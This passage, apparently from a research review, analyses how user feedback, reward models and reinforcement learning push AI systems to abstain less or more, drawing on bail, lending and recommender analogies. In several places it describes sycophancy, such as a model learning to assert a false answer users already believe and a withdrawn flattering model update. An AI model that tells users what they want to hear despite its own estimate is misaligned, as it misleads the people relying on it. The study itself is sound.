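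These were 2024 models under time limits, but the mechanism matters for any model that learns from approval. The ten-update illustration kept the implied threshold fixed at 0.17. If training also lowers d, the implied threshold falls while the system is moving toward it. With b at 3 and c at 0, lowering d from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the implied threshold from 0.58 to 0.38.

More recent experiments suggest that users still miss many errors. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), people used a chatbot to help with computer security tasks. The version meant to give good advice sometimes made things up, which the researchers discovered only when they read the logs. The participants who received the invented advice didn't question it and kept trusting the chatbot. Others followed bad advice that they claimed not to trust. One of them opened two firewall ports and then said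 that they wouldn't trust a chatbot to help the average person set up a computer securely. A developer who assumed that users who follow advice are satisfied with it would have misread this participant as satisfied.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives figures that fit the formula more closely. When the AI gave no hedges, users accepted 59% of its wrong turns and 79% of its correct ones. If rejecting a turn means that the user saw an error in it, d is about 0.41. But users also rejected 21% of the correct turns, and the simple formula assumes that a right answer always satisfies. If f is the probability that a user takes a right answer for a wrong one, answering pays when

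p > (d − (1 + c)/(1 + b))/(d − f).

With d at 0.41, f at 0.21 and c at 0, the threshold is extremely sensitive to b, the weight of a complaint. At b = 1 the threshold is −0.45, so the system should always answer. At b = 3 it is 0.8. Above about 3.8, the system should never answer, because even a certain answer isn't worth the risk of an unfair complaint. A developer who knows how often users accept right and wrong answers, but has only a rough idea of how much a complaint counts, can't tell whether the feedback encourages the system to answer more often or less often.

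Warnings can raise d. When researchers in the same experiment added hedges to exactly the turns they knew were wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns didn't change significantly. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty worked less well, because only 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% when the hedged turn was wrong and from 87% to 49% when it was correct. These second results are only suggestive, because none of the differences was statistically significant.

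Current models give few such warnings without prompting. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers had no hedge at all. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging was only slightly better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did especially badly when a question left out what it referred to. They usually guessed what the user meant, and they stated the guess or mentioned that something was missing in only 5.7% of these answers. Without such a note, users can tell only from an answer's content that it may be about the wrong thing.

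### Confidence and agreement in preference data

Users who can't check an answer may judge it by how confident it sounds. After each reply, Nahar and colleagues also asked participants how confident the AI seemed. Satisfaction rose with apparent confidence, with an average correlation of 0.56 across the replies and nearly as strong a correlation (0.51) for wrong answers alone. The researchers didn't vary confidence independently, so part of the correlation may come from people finding an answer convincing and liking it for the same reason.

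Reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* tested five of them, including the top-ranked model on a standard leaderboard, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. A sound reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, but all five scored it lower. Hedging the right answer instead reduced the models' accuracy at choosing right answers over wrong ones by 22.6% on average. Even if users rated uncertain replies fairly, a reward model like these would penalise the hedges before training began.

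The bias against hedges was fairly easy to reduce. The researchers found the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes hedged answers from plain ones and subtracted it. The reward models then scored plain answers higher on questions they could judge correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. That is close to what a developer would want, but the test didn't include "I don't know" as an answer.

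Sycophancy proved harder to remove and persisted in the same reward models. The researchers class it among the biases that resist this kind of correction, and suggest that such biases are hard to separate from real signs of quality in the preference data. For example, people may well prefer an answer that agrees with them because their view is correct.

Sycophancy matters for abstention because users seldom notice errors they already believe. If a user is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a reply that agrees earns +1, "I don't know" earns −c, and the correct answer, Canberra, may earn −b. The false answer then scores highest and, if b is greater than c, the true one scores lowest. On such questions, a system can learn to answer confidently even when it estimates that the answer is wrong. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is therefore relevant to abstention thresholds,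 even though the problem there was flattery.

### Which reactions reach the developer

So far, b and c have stood for how users feel, but a developer sees only what users do. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and notes that those who do often have extreme opinions. If a fifth of them clicked at random, regardless of the reply, the average scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would all move toward the same value by the same proportion. Training would be slower and less steady, but the implied threshold wouldn't change.

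The threshold does change when some users are more likely to respond than others. Suppose 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, 3% of those who notice an error click thumbs-down, and 0.5% of those who get "I don't know" click thumbs-down. If the developer counts silence as 0, a noticed error lowers the system's average score three times as much as a satisfied user raises it, and "I don't know" lowers it half as much. So b is 3 and c is 0.5, and if users notice 60% of errors, the implied threshold is 0.38. If users who get "I don't know" complain as often as those who notice an error, c is also 3 and the threshold is −0.67, so answering always scores better on average, however unsure the system is. Users who get "I don't know" may be equally annoyed in both cases and differ only in how often they click.

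Some developers look for reactions in the conversation itself, such as "that's wrong" or "thanks, that works", instead of using buttons. Wang and colleagues used a set of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled users' reactions. Users expressed dissatisfaction in about 12% of the conversations and satisfaction in 5%. The figures don't show how many silent users were content, so b can't be estimated from them. But they suggest that complaints are easier to collect than praise, and DRIFT, the training method Wang and colleagues propose, relies on complaints.

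Learning only from complaints would greatly change the implied threshold. If the system gets no reward for satisfied users, answering is the better choice when p exceeds 1 − c/(db). With b at 1, c at 0.2 and d at 0.6, the threshold is 0.67, whereas the same users imply a threshold of 0 when praise counts too. If nobody complains about "I don't know", the best policy is never to answer. Cursor's coding model moved somewhat in that direction when it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions.

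DRIFT works differently from this simple calculation. It takes a reply that a user complained about, shows the current model the complaint, has it write a new reply, and trains it to prefer the new one. Nobody has to check that the new reply is correct. If the user had complained about an "I don't know", the new reply could easily be a guess, and the model would learn to prefer guessing. Wang and colleagues report that WildBench scores improved by about 6% for both model sizes they trained, but WildBench measures abstention poorly, so these gains are weak evidence about how abstention changed.

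In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried a related approach. They used the content of users' reactions, such as wanting clarification, as well as whether the reactions were positive or negative. This improved a model's replies to short test questions but not to the longer, more complex ones in WildBench. Abstention poses a further difficulty, because a complaint about "I don't know" shows that the user wanted an answer, which the developer could have guessed, but doesn't show whether the model had a correct one.

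### When users value an admission of uncertainty

The case for erosion looks weaker when users judge a whole system instead of single replies. At the end of their experiment, Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the AI overall, on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Although participants had strongly disliked each "I'm unable to answer", they rated the AI that always answered only 0.09 points out of 5 higher than the ones that sometimes declined, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people judged systems that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction.

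A developer who trains on overall ratings might therefore see a much smaller c than one who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. But participants rated the answers from an AI that sometimes declined as no more accurate than those from one that never did. Although the average doesn't show it, people with a strong need for definite answers rated the AI that always answered 0.41 points higher. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the users who most dislike "I don't know" seem to notice the fewest errors.

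Abstaining can make users more willing to follow an AI's advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either advised on every decision or stayed silent on some. Participants who considered themselves experts followed the selective adviser's advice more often, while the others tended to follow it less. The adviser was silent on randomly chosen decisions and its advice was always sound, so better advice can't explain the difference. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to self-described experts tiring of weighing each recommendation against their own judgment, which they have to do less often when the adviser sometimes abstains.

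For such users c could be negative, meaning that the system is rewarded for abstaining. If c is −0.2 instead of 0.2, with b at 1 and d at 0.6, the implied threshold rises from 0 to 0.33. But the benefit in this experiment appeared when users accepted other advice, so a signal that scores each reply separately would credit those replies and not the abstention. The participants also knew that the adviser was selective by design, while a chatbot user who gets an unexpected "I don't know" may not know that about the chatbot.

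Some evidence from ordinary use comes from AVA, a World Bank assistant that answers questions from a library of more than 4,000 of the bank's reports. When the reports don't support an answer, AVA says "I don't know", explains why and suggests how to rephrase the question. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, studied it for five months with over 2,200 people in 116 countries. In 20 interviews, users said these replies showed them what the tool covered and gave them a reason to trust it. Continued use was associated with self-reported savings of 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week, though this doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. The 2,259 people who registered made only 3,797 queries between them, so most of them barely used it. AVA's users are also policy professionals who need to cite sources, so an invented statistic can embarrass them more than a minor factual error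 would embarrass a casual user.

Professionals like these may discover an error weeks later, when a colleague checks the report. A cancelled subscription or a later complaint can reflect that discovery, but a thumbs-up given on the day can't. Suppose users notice 60% of errors at once and half of the rest within a month. Counting the late discoveries raises d from 0.6 to 0.8, and with b at 1 and c at 0, the implied threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.38. If finding errors late makes people angrier, raising b to 3, the threshold is 0.69.

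Waiting helps only if users eventually learn whether the answer was right, and Wolczynski and colleagues note that doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was right. Delayed signals can also count against abstaining. Kireyev cites a 2020 study by Li and colleagues in which about 45% of cases where users gave up on a chatbot for good came after a single failure to move the conversation forward. Some users may see "I don't know" as such a failure. If a delayed signal raises d to 0.8 but also raises c to 0.6, then with b at 1 the implied threshold is 0 again.

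## Learning about the questions a system declined to answer

User feedback covers only what users saw, however long a developer waits for it. A user can complain about an "I don't know", but nobody finds out whether the answer the system withheld was right. Suppose a system declines 2,000 of 10,000 questions, and 40% of the withheld answers would have been right. Users missed 800 right answers and avoided 1,200 wrong ones. The developer's records will include some complaints about the abstentions but no record of the 1,200 avoided errors.

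This gap can bias a threshold in either direction. If the developer trains on complaints about "I don't know", the data include the drawbacks of abstaining but not the benefits, so the threshold looks too strict. If the developer trains only on reactions to answers, the data leave out the 800 additional questions the system could have answered correctly, so a threshold that is too strict can stay that way indefinitely.

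### Apple tasting

The standard mathematical model of one-sided feedback comes from *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992). A learner sees a series of apples, some rotten, and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner never finds out which discarded apples were good. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, which gets no correction when it blocks a real email that the user never looks for. For an AI system, answering a question corresponds to tasting an apple, and declining to answer corresponds to discarding it.

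Helmbold and colleagues found a general way to adapt a learner designed for full feedback. Suppose that with full feedback it would taste at most A rotten apples and discard at most B good ones. With one-sided feedback, the adapted learner makes on average at most

A + 2√(T × B)

mistakes over T apples. The square root is the price of exploring. To find good apples among those it would discard, the learner tastes a random share q of them. This leads it to taste at most qT rotten apples, and it discards about 1/q good apples before it catches each of its B mistakes. The total, qT + B/q, is smallest when q = √(B/T), which gives the formula. With 10,000 apples and A and B both at 10, the learner should taste about 3% of the apples it would otherwise discard, and the limit on its mistakes rises from 20 to about 640.

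Raman and colleagues use two cases to show the problem's asymmetry. If all varieties of apple but one are good, a learner can taste everything until it meets the rotten variety, and it makes only one mistake. If only one variety is good, the learner has to keep tasting rotten apples to find it, and even the best method makes a number of mistakes that grows with the square root of T, the number of rounds. With full feedback, the learner makes at most one mistake in either case. Similarly, a chatbot that learns only from reactions to its answers can learn from noticed errors which topics to stop answering, but it gets no feedback about which declined topics it could handle.

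The exploration doesn't have to be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives the first widely applicable method without randomness, and *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* proposes one that uses estimates of its own uncertainty to decide when to explore. Some exploration is still necessary, because a learner that never tastes the apples it doubts can't discover that it was wrong to reject them.

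### Bail and loans

Courts and lenders have the same gap in their records, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. As *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains, a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases them. In the bail data behind *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 45% of the others eventually got out. The remaining 17% of all defendants stayed in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have come back.

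*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a partial solution called contraction, which uses the differences between judges. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would detain, so the lenient judge's cases show how a stricter rule would have worked. A developer who runs two versions of a system, with confidence thresholds of 45% and 70%, can likewise use the first version's answers to see how well the system handles questions that the second version declines. The comparison gives no information about questions where confidence is below 45%, because both versions decline them.

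The German lender Kreditech measured its gap directly by granting 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), these borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those accepted through scoring. Kreditech accepted about 69% of its other applicants. If the 1,967 were typical, the applicants it rejected would have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as those it accepted.

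Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, also had a sample of randomly approved loans. They warn that testing a scoring model only on accepted borrowers makes it look more accurate than it is. Guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved improved the models only modestly. Correcting the tests helped more, and the results suggest a lender who used the corrected tests to choose its acceptance rate would earn about 8% more profit.

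A common correction gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected ones. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that this can't work for types of applicant the lender never accepted. A strict cut-off at 70% confidence creates the same problem, because the system has never answered a question below it. GPT-4o's soft threshold lets through some low-confidence answers that a developer could learn from.

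### How recommender systems narrow their own data

Recommender systems, which choose songs, films or products to show people, are the best-studied case of repeated training on one-sided feedback. Suppose a service has 100 songs and shows each user the five with the highest predicted appeal. Users click on some of them, and the developer retrains the system on the clicks. The service now has new data on those five songs and none on the other 95. The next version will therefore show mostly the same five, even if users would have preferred the sixth.

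*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user picked one, influenced by taste and by the order of the recommendations. The researchers ran every simulation ten times, measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, and compared this with the overlap under a perfect recommender.

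When they trained the recommenders once, after 50 rounds, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level during the next 50. When they instead trained them after ten rounds and again in each of the following 90, the overlap kept growing under all four realistic algorithms, with no matching benefit to users. The overlap generally increased most for the users who were served worst. The effect of a single update trained on user feedback may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of many. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to account for the recommender's influence reduced the overlap and gave users items they liked more.

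*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated users whose tastes changed too. At each of 5,000 steps, a recommender showed a simulated user five of 100 items, and the user's interest in those items shifted slightly depending on whether the user clicked. The paper compared five recommenders, averaging the results over 30 runs. Four quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure. The fifth chose items at random and changed the user's interests much more slowly.

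A little randomness in an otherwise perfectly informed recommender sped up the drift by helping it find the items with the strongest pull, while larger amounts slowed the drift down. Adding new items stopped the drift for three of the five recommenders, though one of the three needed a steady supply rather than a dwindling one.

The drift in this simulation follows largely from its assumptions, and a simulation can't show whether the values in a real product's feedback loop would settle or grow without limit. In the simplest model that Jiang and colleagues analyse, a user's interest x in an item becomes (1 + k)x + b after each exposure. If k is positive, interest almost always grows without limit in one direction or the other. If k is between −2 and 0, it settles at −b/k. The earlier illustration, in which the threshold closed a tenth of its gap to 0.17 at each of ten updates, is a stable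 case with k at −0.1 and b at 0.017.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm to simulate two years of behaviour with eight recommenders, retrained every month. The share of choices that came from recommendations ranged from 0 to 100%. The study measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items are equally popular and close to 1 if a few items get nearly all the demand. On Amazon, the recommender with the largest effect raised the coefficient from 0.71 when users ignored recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. On Last.fm the changes were small, and one recommender spread listening more evenly across artists. On both sites concentration grew more slowly over time, which suggests it was approaching a limit.

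The same group's earlier simulation, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), found that the loop made each person's choices more varied. The 2026 results suggest that this depends on whether people are compared with each other or with themselves over time. At the end of the two years, people who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied choices than those who followed them less. But choices became less varied over time at every level of use.

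The levels tested included zero, so recommendations can't be the whole explanation. The simulated users' own habits may have contributed, since 40% of the items they considered without a recommendation were ones they had chosen before. Similarly, a developer who saw abstention fall over a year of updates would need to compare the system with a version trained without user feedback to tell how much of the fall came from that feedback.

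Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite studies in which recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to, but also a 2023 experiment that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes.

### What carries over to abstention

Like a recommender, a chatbot trained on its users' reactions helps to create the data for its next version. This can also bias testing. Chaney and colleagues note that data collected under one recommender favour similar recommenders. Likewise, a test built from questions that a chatbot chose to answer would leave out those it declined, including the ones on which a change of threshold matters most.

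Recommenders rank items and rarely show nothing at all, so they have no equivalent of an abstention threshold. Users don't rate songs that the service didn't show them, so withheld items tend to stay withheld. If abstention worked the same way, a chatbot that stopped answering tax questions after a run of complaints would get no more thumbs-ups for tax answers, and it might keep declining tax questions even after an update improved its knowledge. The recommender studies are therefore better evidence that caution can become entrenched than that it erodes, because erosion requires a penalty for showing nothing, which recommenders lack.

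Erosion is more plausible in a language model because it uses the same weights for every topic, whereas Jiang and colleagues treat each item as independent. Rewarding the model for confident answers about films could also make it more willing to answer questions about medicines, even if it has declined all of those so far and has no feedback on them. A thumbs-up is also a less direct measure of whether an answer is correct than a click is of what someone wants to watch, so it may reward an error the user didn't notice.

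### Adjusting a threshold after every question

Online learning methods update a system after each question instead of training it in batches. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) covers the usual chatbot case, in which feedback arrives only when the system answers. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study the reverse, in which the system learns the right answer only when it abstains. Their example is a smart speaker that either handles a request itself or sends it to a larger model over the internet. Similarly, a support chatbot that passes difficult questions to human staff can learn the right answers from their replies, while its own mistakes may go unreported.

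The method keeps a list of candidate rules that have made no known mistake. When the rules agree, the system follows them. When they disagree, it usually answers, but with a small probability p it abstains to see the right answer and eliminate the rules that got it wrong. Over T questions this adds about pT abstentions, while the number of mistakes is roughly proportional to 1/p. Ignoring constants, a system facing 10,000 questions could make 100 mistakes with 100 extra abstentions, or ten mistakes with 1,000. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

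*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a method that applies online learning to language models that get feedback through thumbs-up buttons. "Bandit feedback" means that the system learns the result only of the action it took, like a gambler who sees the payout only of the slot machine they played.

1. The system draws a threshold at random from 1,000 values between 0 and 1, favouring those that have done well so far.
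2. The language model writes an answer, and the system scores its confidence by checking how well it agrees with five other answers sampled from the model.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the user sees the answer and gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Otherwise the user sees "I don't know".
4. The system updates the probabilities of the thresholds and moves on to the next question.

One reaction provides information about many thresholds. If an answer with a score of 0.8 gets a thumbs-down, the system can count that against every threshold up to 0.8, since all of them would have let the answer through. If the threshold was 0.9 and the system abstained, any threshold above 0.8 would also have led to "I don't know", but there is no feedback to show how the user would have reacted to the answer at a lower one. Drawing thresholds at random makes the system sometimes try a lower one, much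 as the apple taster samples apples it would normally discard.

The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable share of thumbs-downs among the answers. In a run of 30,000 questions with α at 5%, the method assigns a penalty of 0 to an answer with a thumbs-up, 0.994 to one with a thumbs-down and 0.055 to an abstention. By the general formula, these penalties imply a threshold of about 94%, slightly less than 1 − α. The penalty for abstaining is the same whether or not it annoys the user, so users' dislike of "I don't know" can't lower the threshold. Live feedback can therefore keep a threshold stable if the developer sets the penalty for abstaining.

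Lee and colleagues prove that the share of thumbs-downs approaches the limit or falls below it over time, provided the system doesn't end up abstaining on nearly everything. This holds even if an adversary chooses the questions in response to the system's behaviour. But the guarantee tightens slowly. If the limit is 5% and the system answers half the questions, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the share is below about 19% after 30,000 questions and below 7.5% after a million.

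The method did better than that in experiments. In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a 10% limit, GPT-5.4's error rate fell to about 11%, from 19% when it answered everything. Results were less reliable when hard questions dominated. The next table shows error rates among answered questions when Lee and colleagues mixed TriviaQA with the harder Natural Questions in streams of 60,000 questions, also with a 10% limit.

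| Share of harder questions | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% |

The error rate was roughly 16–21% on the harder questions and 5–7% on the easier ones, whatever the mix of the two, even when the system met the limit overall.

Simulated users gave all the feedback in these experiments. For the two question sets, a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, judged each answer with access to the correct one, and it agreed with human judges about 92% of the time. Real users don't have the correct answer. If they notice 60% of errors and never object to a right answer, a system that keeps thumbs-downs at 10% is wrong about 17% of the time, or 25% if they notice only 40% of errors. If they also reject 21% of right answers, as users did in one experiment described earlier, no threshold can keep thumbs-downs at 10%,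 and the method would push the system towards never answering.

The method also expects a reaction to every answer. If only 2% of users click a button, collecting 30,000 reactions takes 1.5 million answers.

### Grading withheld answers

Developers can check whether a language model would have answered a declined question correctly by having someone grade the withheld answer without showing it to the user. A lender has a harder task, because the only way to find out whether an applicant would repay is to lend the money. If a cut-off outside the model blocked the answer, the answer already exists. If the model itself said "I don't know", the developer has to ask again and require an answer, and this forced guess may differ from what a slightly less cautious version of the model would have said.

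The developer can estimate the share of withheld answers that were right by grading a random sample. Suppose the system declined 2,000 questions, and graders find that 40 of 100 sampled answers were right. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 30% and 50%. Grading 400 answers would halve the standard error.

Whether 100 is enough depends on the penalty L for a wrong answer. The table shows the points per question the system would have averaged by answering every question it declined, for three shares in the likely range. Abstaining scores 0.

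| Penalty L | 30% right | 40% right | 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| 9 | −6.0 | −5.0 | −4.0 |

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 or 9 points, answering would clearly have done harm, and the developer can stop grading. If it is 0.5, the developer can't tell from the sample whether the system should have answered. With a penalty of 3, and if 40% of the answers would have been correct, abstaining on the 2,000 questions avoided a loss of about 2,800 points. User feedback would never have shown this benefit.

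An average over all declined questions can still hide a threshold that is somewhat too strict. To check, the developer can draw a separate sample from just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 75%, and graders check 100 withheld answers with confidence between 65% and 75%. If about 70 are right, the confidence scores are accurate and the system was right to decline. If 85 are right, the scores are too low, and the developer has good reason to lower the threshold because the standard error is under 4 points. Repeating the sample for each version would also provide data for the drift statistics that developers use to check updates.

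Grading also introduces errors that a larger sample doesn't remove. Suppose an automated grader misjudges 8% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones. If 40% of the withheld answers are right, the measured share will be about 42%, which hardly matters. If only 10% are right, the measured share will be about 16%, making the abstentions look less justified than they were. The developer can estimate this bias by having people regrade some of the answers. Sampling also misses questions that users no longer ask. For example, people who have twice been told "I don't know" about tax law may take their tax questions elsewhere.

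Even with perfect grading, the developer wouldn't know how users would have reacted to the withheld answers, including how many of the wrong ones they would have believed. To find out, the developer would have to show some of them. If the system showed one in a hundred of its 2,000 declined answers, 20 users would see answers with a 60% chance of being wrong, and at a response rate of 2% the developer could expect less than one click. A larger trial might be acceptable for a pub-quiz app, but the possible harm would be hard to justify for questions about drug doses.

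## Training experiments in which abstention fell or recovered

For questions with an answer key, such as maths problems, a developer can grade every answer automatically and use the grade as a training reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is a common way to improve reasoning. As on most benchmarks, a right answer usually earns 1 point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, so abstaining never scores higher than guessing.

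If a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Suppose the model writes 16 replies, of which six say "I don't know" and ten are guesses, one of them right. The training method that Terven and colleagues use takes each reply's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other replies. The right guess gets 1 and each of the other 15 replies gets about −0.07. Training makes replies with positive values more likely and replies with negative values less likely. The ten guesses average +0.04, while every "I don't know" gets −0.07. If all the guesses are wrong, every value is 0 and nothing changes, so training can make "I don't know" less likely but never more likely.

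By the L/(1 + L) rule, a penalty of more than 0.11 for a wrong answer would make abstaining the better choice here.

### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how much this rule reduces abstention. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

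They tested the models on three sets of questions that have no answer: 600 maths word problems (UMWP), 1,032 factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" (SelfAware), and 246 altered competition problems (SUM), some with a key number removed. Abstention fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on the word problems, for example, fell from 30% to 8%. The models hadn't abstained much to begin with, averaging 20% or less across the three sets.

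The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which "I don't know" earned 1 point. Each cell in the table shows the result of standard training first, then the result with the unanswerable problems included.

| Model | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, SelfAware | Abstention, SUM | Accuracy, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
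| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

Accuracy fell most on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. On the other four maths tests, no model lost more than five percentage points, and several lost nothing.

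The smallest model lost ten points on AMC23 and barely learned to abstain. Raising the share of unanswerable problems in its training data to 30% led it to abstain on about 90% of unanswerable questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 1% share had little effect, 10% raised abstention to about 80%, and 30% and 50% both raised it to about 95%. At 50%, its average accuracy on answerable problems was about 0.45, compared with 0.55 with no unanswerable problems in training. The two models that already had instruction training often reached their final abstention level within 50 training steps.

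The added problems teach a model to spot unanswerable questions, which is a narrower skill than the results may suggest. The reward gives no credit for abstaining on an answerable question, even when the model is likely to get it wrong. If a question has probability u of being unanswerable and the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is u for abstaining and p for answering, so the model should abstain when u is greater than p. On the question with a 10% chance of success, the model still does best by guessing if u is zero.

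The 0.94 on SelfAware is also hard to interpret because the answerable tests were all in maths. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have done just as well.

### Reasoning training in other models

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar loss in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. AbstentionBench covers 20 models, but its headline result, a 24% average drop in abstention after reasoning training, comes from two of them. The researchers compared s1.1 and a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek R1 with the ordinary models from which they were built. The distilled model learned by copying another model's output, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about rewards. The stage-by-stage test of Tülu 3, described earlier, is more direct because abstention fell after the stage that used verifiable rewards.

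The drop also appeared on maths and science questions, where reasoning training helps most. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of unanswerable maths questions and less often on another. The models often gave a definite answer even when their reasoning contained doubts. They therefore seem to keep some ability to recognise a bad question after the training, even when the final reply doesn't show it.

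Later studies found similar effects. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six pairs, and reasoning training shifted the balance towards answering. The reasoning models also wrote long responses to questions where they should have abstained. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a test of models that give personalised answers, found that training with verifiable rewards did not get models to abstain and lowered every model's calibration score by 0.8 to 4.0 points.

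Prompts can restore some abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing when a model shouldn't give a definite answer, and abstention rose in both ordinary and reasoning models with little increase in needless abstention. Stating a penalty was much less effective. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and asked them to maximize their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

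The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA did abstain more as the stakes rose. This may be because their prompts stated the confidence threshold, while Mohamadi and colleagues left the models to work it out from the penalty.

### Rewards for abstaining

A developer can also change the reward directly. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*) gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a value between −0.5 and 0.3 for "I don't know". They trained two small models on multiple-choice medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The table adds the threshold the general formula gives for each "I don't know" reward.

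| Reward for "I don't know" | Best threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the pattern fits the formula well. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model has no reason to abstain at a reward of −0.5, and neither model did.

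Granite lost little reward by abstaining on every question at 0.3, even though this looks like a training failure. Always abstaining scores 0.3 points per question, and the behaviour Granite learned at a reward of 0 would have scored about 0.32. A weak model has few answers worth giving when the threshold is strict. Qwen, which could answer more questions correctly, still answered 59% of them under the same reward.

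Even a small reward for abstaining can have a large effect. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right short answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering earned more on average only when the chance of being right was above 10%. They also trained on long answers, with a reward that required every claim to be correct. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 66% to 19%, and its right answers rose from 34% to 41%. It answered almost every question before training and declined about 40% afterwards.

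In MiMo-7B, the second model trained, errors dropped steeply in the first 40 steps, and accuracy rose noticeably only after that. Models seem to learn caution faster than facts. Long-form answers also became shorter. On one test of biographies, Qwen's answers fell from an average of 16.6 claims to 5.2, and it refused about 30% of the questions. The scoring counted an answer with no claims as correct, which inflates the accuracy figures for that test.

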